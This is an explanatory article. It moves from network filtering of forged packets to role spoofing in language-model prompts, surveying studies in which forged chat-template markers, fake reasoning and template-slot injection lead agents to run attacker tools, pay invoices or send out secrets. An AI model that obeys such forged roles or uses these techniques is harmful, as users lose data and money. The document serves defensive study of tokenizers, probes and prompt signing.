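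Privately emailing networks that let out forged packets probably made no difference to how fast they fixed the problem. *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019) describes 1,877 such emails that the researchers sent between 2016 and 2018 to networks that had failed the Spoofer test. After the emails stopped, networks went on fixing the problem at the same rate. One network, listed as ACS-INTERNET, was first caught letting out forged packets in September 2016 and was still doing so in CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Sep 2025* (2025). CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) lists it as fixed.

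Incentives don't fully explain the lack of filtering. A network can also protect itself by dropping packets that arrive from outside but claim to come from inside, yet Luckie and colleagues found that at least two thirds of the networks they tested didn't do this. In the January 2026 measurements, 66.6% still didn't.

| January 2026, IPv4 | Outgoing packets (protects others) | Incoming packets (protects the network itself) |
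|---|---|---|
| Networks that filter consistently | 11.0% | 3.9% |
| Networks that filter in some places only | 3.2% | 29.6% |
| Networks that don't filter | 85.8% | 66.6% |
| Address blocks with consistent filtering | 11.2% | 24.4% |

The first row seems to contradict the model because large networks often filter incoming packets in only some places. Measured by address block, filtering incoming packets, which protects the network itself, is about twice as common as filtering outgoing ones. The comparison is rough, because Wang and colleagues could test about 38,000 networks for incoming packets and fewer than 3,000 for outgoing ones. Private benefit appears to help adoption, but most networks don't filter even when they would be the ones protected.

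Reputation may help too. Among members of MANRS, a voluntary programme in which network operators commit to good routing practice, 37.5% filtered outgoing packets consistently, compared with 10.1% of other networks. In 2019, Luckie and colleagues found no such difference. Wang and colleagues do not claim to know whether membership changed what operators do or operators who already filter became more likely to join.

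Some operators try to filter forged packets but make mistakes. For the OSAVRoute study, Wang and colleagues worked with a national internet provider that believed it had filters at every boundary between its city networks and its backbone. About 10% of the addresses they tested could still send forged packets out. In most of the affected address blocks, this happened because the provider's engineers had assumed that the routers would drop any packet not covered by a rule, when by default the routers let such packets through.

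Luckie and colleagues argue that the only likely way to reach the remaining networks is for equipment makers to turn filtering on by default. Operators who never think about forged packets would then filter them unless they deliberately turned filtering off.

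## Forged role markers and the tokenizer's part in stopping them

Defaults also matter in the software that runs language models. Suppose an attacker puts the exact characters of a role marker in a web page that an AI agent fetches. The tokenizer runs on the server, so the server's operator decides whether the model receives those characters as the reserved token or as several ordinary ones.

The simplest defence against role spoofing is to encode any role markers in user text as ordinary tokens, which doesn't require the operator to retrain the model. In Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, the marker that opens a message is twelve characters long and can reach the model as one reserved token or as six ordinary ones. Both decode to the same characters, so the server's logs look the same either way.

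### What tokenizers do by default

OpenAI warned about the problem in a 2023 note on ChatML, its format for conversations. The note showed a conversation as a list, with the markers and the text between them as separate items. It also showed the same conversation as a single string, called that format unsafe, and compared the risk to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and a poorly written program runs them.

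By default, the main encoding function in tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer library, stops with an error if the text contains the characters of a special token. The developer must specify whether to allow the token or treat the characters as ordinary text. This default is safe but can be inconvenient. For example, an application that summarises documentation about chat templates would need to handle the error.

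Hugging Face chose the opposite default. Its *Tokenizer* documentation describes an option, split_special_tokens, that is off unless a developer turns it on. While it is off, the tokenizer converts a marker in the text into a single reserved token. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, dates the option to August 2023 and quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said the default looks convenient but could be as dangerous as SQL injection.

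Willison hoped that Hugging Face's function for applying chat templates would handle typed markers correctly, but had not confirmed that it did. This is difficult because the template is usually applied before tokenization. vLLM, a widely used program for serving open models, uses the template to turn the whole list of messages into one string, then tokenizes the string. By then nothing distinguishes the template's own markers from those in untrusted text. Turning on the splitting option would break up the genuine markers too, so the operator has to encode the untrusted text separately. Hugging Face calls it safer to apply the template and tokenize in one step, but its stated reason is that this avoids duplicated tokens.

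*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song et al., 2026) tested vLLM 0.11.0 by putting six chat and tool markers into user messages and tool results. Every one reached the model as a reserved token.

The same weakness has let strangers crash servers. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44222*, a vulnerability notice, covers vLLM versions from 0.6.1 until the fix in 0.20.0. In those versions, a text message that spelled out an image placeholder could crash the program, which tried to process an image that wasn't there. In *Token Injection*, a talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference, Ding (2025) demonstrated a crash of this kind in Ollama, another program for running models, and blamed the mixing of control and data in one stream.

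Mistral AI, a French developer of open models, changed its tokenizer so that users can't forge role markers by typing them. Its first tokenizer encoded the markers around a user's message as ordinary text, which a user could also type. According to Mistral AI's *Control Tokens*, all later versions insert the markers directly as token numbers. The documentation shows the markers as bracketed names for human readers, but typing those names doesn't produce the tokens. vLLM passes conversations for Mistral's tokenizer to Mistral's own encoder, which returns token numbers, so the same server program can be safe with one model and exposed with another.

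| Software | What a typed marker becomes by default |
|---|---|
| tiktoken | Nothing: the function stops with an error |
| Hugging Face tokenizers | One reserved token |
| vLLM 0.11.0, as tested by Zhan and colleagues | One reserved token |
| Mistral's own encoder | Ordinary text |

Outsiders usually can't check how a commercial provider handles typed markers, because the provider's interface accepts text and doesn't reveal the tokens.

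### ChatInject

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) measured how much a forged template adds to an ordinary prompt injection on two benchmarks. InjecAgent gives an agent a poisoned tool result and records whether it then calls the attacker's tool. AgentDojo runs an agent through complete tasks, such as making bank payments or booking travel, and counts an attack as successful only if the agent does everything the attacker asked for.

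In the plain version of the attack, the tool result contained an attention-grabbing line followed by the attacker's instruction. The forged version used the target model's own chat template to format the same line as a system message and the instruction as a user message.

| Attack success rate | AgentDojo, plain | AgentDojo, forged | InjecAgent, plain | InjecAgent, forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
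| Qwen3-235B | 17.5% | 54.8% | 8.5% | 39.4% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.3% | 51.4% | 0.0% | 14.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.0% | 17.2% | 50.1% | 79.4% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3% | 20.3% | 0.0% | 57.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 5.9% | 29.3% | 15.7% | 67.4% |
| Grok-2 | 6.1% | 19.3% | 16.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 5.18% | 32.05% | 15.13% | 45.90% |

GPT-oss and GLM-4.5 almost never followed the plain injection, so resistance to ordinary injections is weak evidence of resistance to forged roles. The forgery also interfered with the user's own tasks. Kimi K2 completed 71.5% of its AgentDojo tasks under the plain attack and 35.0% under the forged one.

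A forged template can also contain an invented conversation in which the user discusses the attacker's request and the assistant agrees. Including one raised average attack success on InjecAgent to 52.33%.

Chang and colleagues also tried the open models' templates on three closed models, whose templates are secret. GPT-oss's template raised attack success against GPT-4o on AgentDojo from 6.4% to 40.1%, and Grok-2's raised it against Grok-3 from 8.2% to 37.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more resistant, and most borrowed templates worked worse on it than plain text.

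On the two models tested, forged templates succeeded more often against prompt-based defences than plain injections did against no defence. These defences warned the model about injected instructions, put delimiters around tool results, or repeated the user's request. Separate programs that look for injections made attacks succeed less often, but they removed the entire tool result whenever they flagged something, which often left the agent unable to finish its task.

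These results don't show whether the attack works because of the reserved tokens or because the text looks like the template. One experiment suggested the tokens matter: when Chang and colleagues replaced the template's letters with similar-looking Unicode characters, the success rate on Qwen3 fell from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same as for a plain injection. But the replacement changed the text as well as the tokens, so either could have caused the fall.

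### Same text, different tokens

Zhan and colleagues kept the forged text identical and varied only whether its four role markers reached the model as reserved tokens or split into ordinary ones. They took 400 cases from each of InjecAgent's two attack types, direct harm (the attacker's tool does something damaging) and data stealing. In every case, the forged text ended the tool result, opened a system message containing the attacker's instruction, and then reopened a user message.

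Splitting the markers also makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, and an unusual sequence of tokens might affect a model by itself. The researchers therefore added a control that kept the reserved tokens and split ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until the prompt had exactly the same length. They defined the effect of the reserved tokens as

Δ = success rate with reserved tokens and matched length − success rate with split markers

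They ran each comparison three to five times and accepted a gap only if it was statistically significant in every run.

| Model and attack | Reserved | Reserved, matched length | Split | Plain words, no markers | Δ (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct harm | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, data stealing | 99.5% | 99.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% | 50 |
| GLM-4.5, direct harm | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60 |
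| GLM-4.5, data stealing | 92.3% | 92.7% | 27.2% | 8.0% | 66 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, direct harm | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 59 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, data stealing | 76.9% | 78.6% | 39.3% | 57.8% | 39 |
| Qwen3-8B, direct harm | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B, data stealing | 90.9% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 41.6% | Under 1 |

On three of the four model families, splitting the markers reduced attack success by 39 to 66 points, although every character in the prompt stayed the same. The extra tokens alone made almost no difference. The gap remained with the extra tokens right next to the markers and with different software running the models.

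The figures for Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS overstate what an operator gains by splitting markers. Once the markers are split, the forged template does worse on these models than an injection written in plain words. An attacker could leave out the markers and still succeed against Llama-3.1 in 51.6% of the direct-harm cases. Splitting the markers removes the advantage of forging a role, but the models remain susceptible to injected instructions.

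On AgentDojo, where a successful attack takes several steps, the gaps were smaller, with a Δ of 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B across 409 pairings of user and attacker tasks. On banking tasks, splitting the markers cut the success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1 from 22.5% to 6.7%, while the share of user tasks the model completed stayed about the same (26.6% and 24.0%).

The results contradict an earlier study by Deng and colleagues, who split markers into single characters on Qwen3-8B and found that the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues reproduced this result by forcing the model to begin a tool call and measuring which tool it would name. But when they let Qwen3-8B respond freely, the same kind of splitting lowered the attacker's success by 54 points. Deng and colleagues' measure was so close to its maximum that it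 could barely show an effect.

### Why Qwen3-8B still followed the forged message

Reserved markers seem to get their influence from chat training, where they appear only at the real start of a message. Zhan and colleagues compared three models before and after this training. All three favoured the attacker's tool more when the markers were reserved tokens after training, but before it only the smallest model did, and by a negligible amount.

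A model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The researchers left the tokens in place and swapped only the vectors at the markers. When they used the vector of an unrelated reserved token, the attack on Llama-3.1 still succeeded 96.1% of the time. It succeeded only 58.4% of the time when they used the average of the vectors for the ordinary tokens that spell the marker. The model was therefore responding to something in the reserved tokens' vectors that the spelling alone didn't supply.

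Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it acts, which gave it another way to infer, from the characters alone, that a new message seemed to have started. When the researchers turned the reasoning off, success with split markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while success with reserved tokens rose slightly. The gap between the two (Δ) grew from 8 to 50 points.

Capitalising one letter in each split marker lowered the attack's success rate by 39 points on Qwen3-8B, but changed it by less than 10 points on each of the other models. Qwen3-8B apparently detected its own template's markers even as ordinary text, and reasoning led it to act on them.

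Splitting a forged role marker into ordinary tokens protects a model less than separate signalling protects a telephone network. A caller's whistle has no effect on a modern exchange, but the marker's characters still reach the model, which can act on their apparent meaning.

### Markers that the standard option misses

Hugging Face's splitting option applies only to tokens that a model's configuration declares "special". Many developers declare their role markers special but add the markers for tool calls and tool results as ordinary vocabulary entries. When someone types one of these tool markers, the tokenizer turns it into a single token even with the option on, and gives no warning.

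Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face that had a chat template and a tokenizer they could load without custom code. These models used 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these, covering 255 models, the option left between 1 and 19 tool-related markers untouched, with a median of 4. The count includes markers around reasoning, tool calls and tool results. The affected models included Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Llama-3.1 or GPT-oss.

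Turning on the option for an affected model protects the system role but leaves open the channel through which strangers' text arrives. Email has a similar gap when a domain owner publishes a policy of "reject" for the main domain and "none" for its subdomains. The census describes the models' configuration files, though, not how companies run the models. Since the option is off by default, some operators probably don't split any markers.

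To test whether the gap matters, the researchers used only the missed markers to forge a block that ended the current tool result and began a false second one. On the four models they tested, the attack's success rate was 9.4 to 19.9 points higher when the markers were encoded as reserved tokens than when the same text was split into ordinary tokens. The false tool result still succeeded less often than a false system message, by 18 points on Qwen3-32B and 51 on GLM-4.5.

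The remedy is to encode trusted and untrusted text separately, using a copy of the tokenizer that doesn't recognise added markers for the untrusted text. (A few models, such as Kimi K2, need a further restriction because their tool markers are part of the basic vocabulary.) Zhan and colleagues warn against calling the tokenizer's underlying splitting algorithm directly as a shortcut. It handles the markers correctly, so a quick test would pass, but it drops leading spaces, damages some accented letters and deletes emoji.

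Their own encoder had little effect on normal use. It changed no tokens in 562 harmless tool results. Agents completed 69.0% of 57 AgentDojo tasks with the encoder and 64.9% without it. That difference is well within what chance could produce, though a test this small could have missed a loss of several points. The encoder requires the operator to know which parts of a prompt are untrusted.

Attackers who adapted to the defence by using substitutes with no reserved tokens regained most of their lost success. Their success rate came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the rate without the defence.

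### Forgery before the tokenizer runs

An application can also create a false role by mistake before the text reaches a tokenizer. Many developers write a prompt as a text template with slots for a customer's email or a retrieved document. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, a toolkit for building AI applications, a template can contain tags for several messages. The toolkit fills the slots, then builds the list of messages from the tags.

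Microsoft's *Protecting against Prompt Injection Attacks in Chat Prompts* (2024) explains that inserted text could imitate the tags that separate messages, ending the user's message early and adding a system message. A careful tokenizer can't prevent this, because the false message already has a real "system" label before tokenization, so the chat template gives it a real reserved marker.

Microsoft solved this by encoding inserted text by default, so that characters such as angle brackets no longer count as part of a tag. After the toolkit builds the list of messages, it restores the original characters, which are now safely inside the user's message. Developers can switch off the protection for one variable or for everything, for instance to insert a whole message they trust.

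This works because the encoding is designed for the program that reads the tags. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) studies what happens when the filled template goes to the model as one piece of text and no program reads the tags first. Handlebars is a popular templating language designed for web pages. A slot in double braces escapes characters that have a special meaning in HTML, while a slot in triple braces inserts the text unchanged. Escaping rewrites angle brackets, but not square brackets, colons or the hash signs that mark headings.

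Rashidi ran 5,760 trials on four models, using 16 scenarios and seven prompt styles. In half the attacks, the inserted text was an instruction to abandon the task and output a code word. The pattern was clearest in the results for GPT-4o mini.

| Style of role marker | Share of marker types that survive escaping | Success, unescaped | Success, escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | None | 56% | 12% |
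| XML tags | None | 94% | 75% |
| ChatML | None | 15% | 10% |
| Llama-2 | One third | 33% | 0% |
| Markdown headings | All | 88% | 88% |
| "Human:" and "Assistant:" | All | 100% | 100% |
| No markers | Not applicable | 88% | 90% |

Escaping helped only where it happened to damage the markers. Each figure comes from 16 scenarios run three times, so the smaller differences mean little. An instruction with no markers succeeded in about nine out of ten trials, more often than several of the forged roles did. This comparison may understate the effect of forging a role, because in each style the developer's genuine instructions carried the same kind of marker and may have been harder to override.

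Differences between models were larger than the effect of escaping. GPT-4.1 mini followed the instruction in 96% of unescaped trials and 94% of escaped ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed it. Escaping had no statistically significant effect on any model in the other half of the attacks, which tried to extract a secret from the prompt.

Rashidi sent every prompt through a commercial interface as a single user message, so the markers arrived as ordinary text. Unescaped slots would probably be more dangerous on a server that turns typed markers into reserved tokens. Rashidi recommends keeping the escaping on, neutralising the markers of the chat format in use, and adding a structural defence such as StruQ, which trains a model to take instructions from only one channel.

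## How language models judge who is speaking

A DMARC check compares domain names, so the wording of a forged email can't change the result. A language model has no separate program for checking roles. During training, it learns to infer them from role markers together with other cues, such as writing style and position in the conversation. Text that someone else writes to sound like the user can therefore influence the model more than the correct role marker does.

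### An exact rule, and why a model may not learn it

If the tokenizer never produces reserved tokens from untrusted text, a model could identify the speaker without error by finding the last reserved token that opens a message and reading the role name after it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, proved that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, needs only two layers to do this. The first layer marks each role name that comes right after a reserved opening token, and the second finds the most recent marked name.

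With different weights, the same network follows worse rules. It can guess the speaker from the words in the message, or it can trust anything that looks like an opening marker, including an imitation made of ordinary tokens. A simplified version of its calculation is

*z* = (1 − *w*)·*C* + *w*·*r*

A positive *z* means "user" and a negative *z* means "tool". The content score *C* is the average, over the message's words, of log(probability in a user message ÷ probability in a tool result). *r* is +1 if the network reads the role name "user" and −1 if it reads "tool", and *w* is the weight on the role name.

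Suppose a fetched web page is written like a user's request, in words that are typically three times as likely in user messages as in tool results. *C* is then log 3, or about 1.1, and *r* is −1 because the real role is "tool". A network that uses only the role name (*w* = 1) correctly scores the page −1. One that uses only content scores it 1.1 and mistakes it for a user message. With equal weights the score is 0.05, so the network is still narrowly wrong. If the page also contains an imitation marker followed by "user", a network that treats imitation markers as real also gets an *r* of +1.

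| Rule the network follows | Ordinary conversation | User's style imitated | Markers imitated | Both imitated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by content | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Trust real and imitation markers | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Trust reserved tokens only | Right | Right | Right | Right |

The entries for content hold with high probability, since an unusual message can mislead that rule by chance.

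All three rules work on ordinary training conversations, where users sound like users and nobody has planted imitation markers. In Edelman and colleagues' construction, a network that treats imitation markers as real produces the same outputs on such data as one that ignores them, so the training examples don't favour either. Ordinary data therefore leaves a network free to learn a bad rule, though this doesn't prove that real training leads to one.

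### Measuring who the model takes the speaker to be

Ye and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICML machine learning conference in July 2026, looked for the rule inside existing models. They took 250 passages of web text with no particular speaker and made five copies of each, wrapping each copy in the markers for a different role: system, user, assistant, tool, or the reasoning that some models write before they answer. Only the markers differed between copies, so any consistent difference in the model's internal activity had to come from the markers.

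They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the vector representing a token partway through the model and estimates the probability of each role. A token's user score is its probability for "user", and its reasoning score is its probability for "reasoning" (the paper calls these Userness and CoTness).

In a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, about growing tomatoes, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%. The score was 83% when the researchers removed all the markers, and 85% when they put the whole conversation inside one user message, which marked every word as the user's. The probe had learned only the effect of markers, but text in the style of reasoning produced the same effect without them.

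The researchers repeated the test on 200 conversations and four open models, this time with tool markers around the text, as if an agent had fetched it from a web page.

| Text written by users | User score with user markers | User score with tool markers | Tool score with tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
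| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

If the models had relied on the markers, the user scores in the third column would have been close to zero. Ye and colleagues use the term "role confusion" for cases where text that imitates a role takes on that role's authority.

Position can also override a marker. In gpt-oss-20b, unmarked text at the start of a conversation had a system score close to 100%, while a genuine system message 100 tokens in scored only 5%.

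### From perceived role to attack success

To test whether these scores matter for security, Ye and colleagues added fake reasoning to harmful requests, written in the style of the target model's own reasoning. This raised the attack success rate on six OpenAI models from 2025 from at most 4% to about 60% on average. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), so compliance doesn't seem to have depended on the quality of the argument.

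The researchers then had another model rewrite the invented reasoning in ordinary prose while keeping the argument. Average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the reasoning score of the invented text fell from 79% to 29%. Across 626 attempts on that model, attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest reasoning scores and 90% in the group with the highest.

A similar pattern appeared when the attack came from a web page. The researchers kept one command fixed, which told an agent to send out a file of secrets, and varied the text around it in 212 ways. Some versions named the speaker. In 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the success rate rose from 2% where the command had the lowest user scores to 70% where it had the highest. The score still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the named speaker. In their regression, a user score ten percentage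 points higher went with about 1.8 times the odds of success.

Changing the style or framing of a text can affect a model in other ways, so these experiments don't prove that the perceived role alone caused the difference. Edelman and colleagues also call the probes inconsistent, and got better readings by training them on whole made-up conversations instead of single messages.

An outside test gave mixed support. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested adapted role probes on two newer open models in October, using 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless prompts for each model. They measured how often a randomly chosen injection scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, where 50% is no better than guessing.

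| Injections compared with harmless prompts | Role probe, Qwen3.6-35B | Role probe, Gemma 4 26B | Attention measure, Qwen3.6-35B | Attention measure, Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injections that succeeded | 82% | 80% | 95% | 89% |
| Injections that failed | 63% | 76% | 69% | 64% |

The role probe picked out successful injections better than failed ones on both models, as role confusion would predict, but the gap on Gemma was small. A measure of how far the model's attention had moved away from the user's task picked out the successful ones better than the probe did. The test wasn't an exact replication, because Gupta and Tembey scored resemblance to system text, while Ye and colleagues had scored resemblance to user text.

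### Separating style from structure

Probes need access to a model's internal activity, which outsiders don't have for commercial models. Edelman and colleagues therefore picked a short snippet from a conversation, asked the model whether the message containing it was a tool result, and compared the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No".

To test content cues, the researchers joined several genuine messages into one without markers, so that, for instance, a user's words appeared inside a tool result. To test structural cues, they filled the messages with random web text, which gives no hint of the speaker, and added imitation markers. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong about misleading content but did badly on imitation markers. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes on misleading content than on imitation markers alone.

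The answers depended on the wording of the question, and the researchers used whichever style of imitation marker worked best on each model. The results are therefore stronger evidence that models have different weaknesses than they are evidence of how often each weakness would matter in practice.

### Training against one cue leaves the other

Developers can train a model on examples of attacks, but this may only replace one unreliable rule with another. Edelman and colleagues demonstrated the problem with small two-layer networks and artificial conversations. The tokens in user and tool messages came from different distributions, and each role required a different kind of reply, so the reply showed which role the network had inferred.

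Training imitated the stages that a chat model goes through:

1. The network learned from text that mostly had no markers, though a tenth of it had markers made of ordinary tokens.
2. It then learned from conversations with reserved markers. By the end, it was nearly always right on ordinary conversations, but a tool message with user-like content misled it. Imitation markers alone did not.
3. Finally, it learned from conversations with misleading content and correct replies. Misleading content stopped working, but imitation markers now succeeded.

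An attack that combined the two still worked, though slightly less often. It worked because, after the last stage, the network's attention went to the latest role name, whether or not the marker before it was real. Before that stage, attention went mostly to nearby content.

Qwen3.5-27B, a full-sized open model, had similar trouble. The researchers trained one copy to resist misleading content and another to resist imitation markers, then tested both on attacks that neither had been trained on.

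| Correct answers about who was speaking | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitation of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitation of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Training against imitation markers didn't help at all with misleading content. Training against misleading content helped somewhat with unfamiliar markers, but not with imitations of the model's own markers. A developer who tested only the kind of attack used in training would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

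Edelman and colleagues accept that future models may resist both kinds of attack if developers include both in training. They consider this approach brittle because it wouldn't guarantee that the model had learned the exact rule.

In a June 2026 write-up, Ye and colleagues report that most closed frontier models now resist invented reasoning. The models seem to do this by treating text that sounds like reasoning as suspect, including their own, rather than by reading the markers correctly.

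### How often agents obey a forged user

Edelman and colleagues also measured how far a forged user message could stand in for a real one. They used AgentDojo's workspace tasks and drew more than a hundred random pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task for each model. In the control condition, the user really did ask for the attacker's task after the first one was finished. In the attack, the same request came inside a tool result that imitated both the markers and the style of a continuing conversation. They then calculated

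ratio = success rate when forged ÷ success rate when the user really asks

| Model, tested in a study from October 2026 | Ratio | Forged in a tool result | User really asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
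| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

The ratio compares how often a model carries out forged requests with how often it carries out the same requests from the user, so it isn't an attack success rate. Claude Opus 5 carried out fewer than a third of the forged requests, about as many as when the user asked. Its ratio is above 100%, but the excess is within the margin of error. Many of AgentDojo's attack tasks are obviously malicious, so a model may refuse them whoever seems to be asking. Those refusals limit the damage, but they don't help when the attacker wants something a real user might reasonably request.

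A second test used only requests of that kind. The researchers drew the user's and the attacker's tasks from the same pool, which included forwarding an email and paying an invoice. Forged requests succeeded at least 98.5% of the time against five commercial models and 72.5% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Both tests favored the attacker, who could put any characters into a tool result without the application escaping them. AgentDojo normally escapes tool results by writing them in YAML, a structured format. With that default restored, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was 86.6%, but the attack didn't work on Claude Opus 5. When tool results were written in JSON, another common format, with quotation marks and line breaks escaped, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. Escaping made the forgery less convincing, but in three of these four combinations the models still obeyed it in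 most of the cases where they would have obeyed the user.

The researchers state that the tokenizers encoded the imitation markers as ordinary text, but outsiders can't confirm this for commercial models. If a provider's tokenizer had encoded a typed marker as a reserved token, the failure would be partly due to the tokenizer and not only to the model's judgement.

### Why imitation markers did worse on open models

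These results seem to conflict with the same-bytes experiment by Zhan and colleagues in September 2026. There, splitting forged markers into ordinary tokens cut attack success by 39 to 66 points on three of four open model families. Edelman and colleagues suggest that the attack works on modern models if the attacker implements it properly. That may partly explain the difference, but the studies also differ in several other ways.

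Zhan and colleagues forged a system message, using one fixed text for each model family, while Edelman and colleagues forged a continuing conversation with the user. The two studies also measured success differently. Claude Opus 4.8 carried out 22.0% of the forged requests, which would look like a weak attack in Zhan and colleagues' tables, but the same result gives a ratio of 63.1%. Nobody can calculate this ratio from Zhan and colleagues' figures because their study had no control in which a real user asked for the attacker's task.

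The main agent tests in the two studies also used entirely different models. Qwen3-8B, the exception in the September study, followed split markers almost as often as reserved ones when it reasoned before acting, but much less often when it didn't. Commercial models that reason at length may also infer from the text alone that a new message has begun, though neither study tested this.

The two results are compatible if reserved tokens are a strong cue but not a necessary one.

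### Recognising a role and giving it authority

Role markers affect behaviour, even if style can override them. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen and colleagues planted a false claim in a model's reasoning, then repeated it word for word under different roles and asked the model to check it. On logic puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's reasoning. It rejected the claim 27% of the time when a tool message repeated it, and 93% of the time when a user message did. The test used only 30 puzzles, but the gap is large. The marker may matter more here because a bare claim doesn't sound much like any particular speaker.

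Ye and colleagues argue that models follow the wrong instruction mainly because they misidentify the speaker, but a model might also identify the speaker correctly and still follow the wrong instruction. In 160 conflicts between system and user instructions, the balance between a prompt's system and user scores helped to predict which side gpt-oss-20b would follow. Given one case in which the user won and one in which the system won, the balance ranked them correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, which leaves much unexplained.

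In August, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, studied how eight models respond when the system message and the user conflict, such as when the system message asks for JSON and the user asks for plain prose. As a comparison, they put both instructions in the user's message and measured how often the model followed the first one. Moving that instruction to the system message raised compliance by 45 percentage points on Gemma-4-31B but lowered it by 29 points on Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts.

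A probe of Llama's internal activity just before it replied predicted with 97% accuracy which side would win, compared with 80% when using only the type of conflict and the wording styles. The model therefore had an internal signal of the outcome, even though it usually sided with the user. This doesn't settle whether the model misjudged who was speaking or ranked the speakers wrongly, because a signal can predict the winner without correctly identifying the speaker.

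Some models give more weight to a plain-text description of the source than to the real role. In *Position, Role or Label?* (October 2026), Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava collected nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open models. They compared placing an operator's policy in the genuine system or developer message with placing the same text at the start of a user message, under a line calling it the operator's policy. In tasks about which tool to call or where to write a file, the policy won fewer conflicts from the genuine message than from the user message on every model, by 6 to 49 points.

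Order also mattered. When two conflicting instructions shared one message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the instructions were in separate messages, that share fell to between 23% and 63%. The effect of the real role also varied by model family. When a policy in the opening system message conflicted with later instructions, every Qwen model followed the later instructions in most cases, while gpt-oss mostly followed the policy when it took an action.

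Telling a model that a source is trustworthy doesn't always make much difference to what it does. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 450 tasks, changing only whether the prompt described a source as trusted or untrusted. The agents' actions changed in 5.4% of cases with competing evidence and 1.7% of cases with supporting evidence.

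## Signing prompts and messages

A label that marks a source as trustworthy may be forged. Cryptography can prevent this, and since 2024 researchers and companies have proposed several ways to sign the parts of a prompt. The value of each depends mainly on what checks the signature. Ordinary code can verify a signature exactly and stop if the check fails, but a model given a "verified" tag only receives more text, which it weighs with the rest of the prompt.

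### A secret word

*Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024), an early proposal that used no cryptography, considers an assistant that can delete a user's emails and also reads messages from strangers. Before the user's request reaches the model, an encoder program replaces any word that means "delete" with a secret nonsense word. The model turns the nonsense word into the real deletion command, and turns the ordinary word "delete" into an invalid command that produces an error. A stranger's email can ask for deletion in any language, but it won't contain the secret word.

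Suo tested direct, multilingual, reworded and implied commands on ChatGPT-4 with written instructions and on a small open model that had been fine-tuned. No attacker's command succeeded against either. ChatGPT-4 handled every genuine command correctly, while the fine-tuned model handled between 73% and 100% correctly, depending on the group of commands.

The attackers in this test used only ordinary words for deletion. None tried to make the model reveal the secret word, which is the obvious next step, since the model has to know the word to recognise it. The encoder was also a language model, and it would presumably sign a "delete" in text the user had merely pasted.

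### Fences and hashes

Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, used real signatures. The application encloses each part of the prompt in a pair of tags, called a fence. The opening tag has labels for the type of content, its source, the time, and a rating such as "trusted" or "untrusted". The application then computes

*s* = Sign(private key, *H*(content ‖ labels))

Here ‖ joins two pieces of text, and *H* is a hash function, which reduces any text to a short fingerprint. A gateway between the application and the model checks every signature with the public key and rejects the whole prompt if any check fails. Because the signature covers the labels, nobody without the private key can change "untrusted" to "trusted" without invalidating the signature.

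In this scheme, the application signs a web page with the label "untrusted", and the page's author signs nothing. A valid signature therefore shows only that the application gave the page that label.

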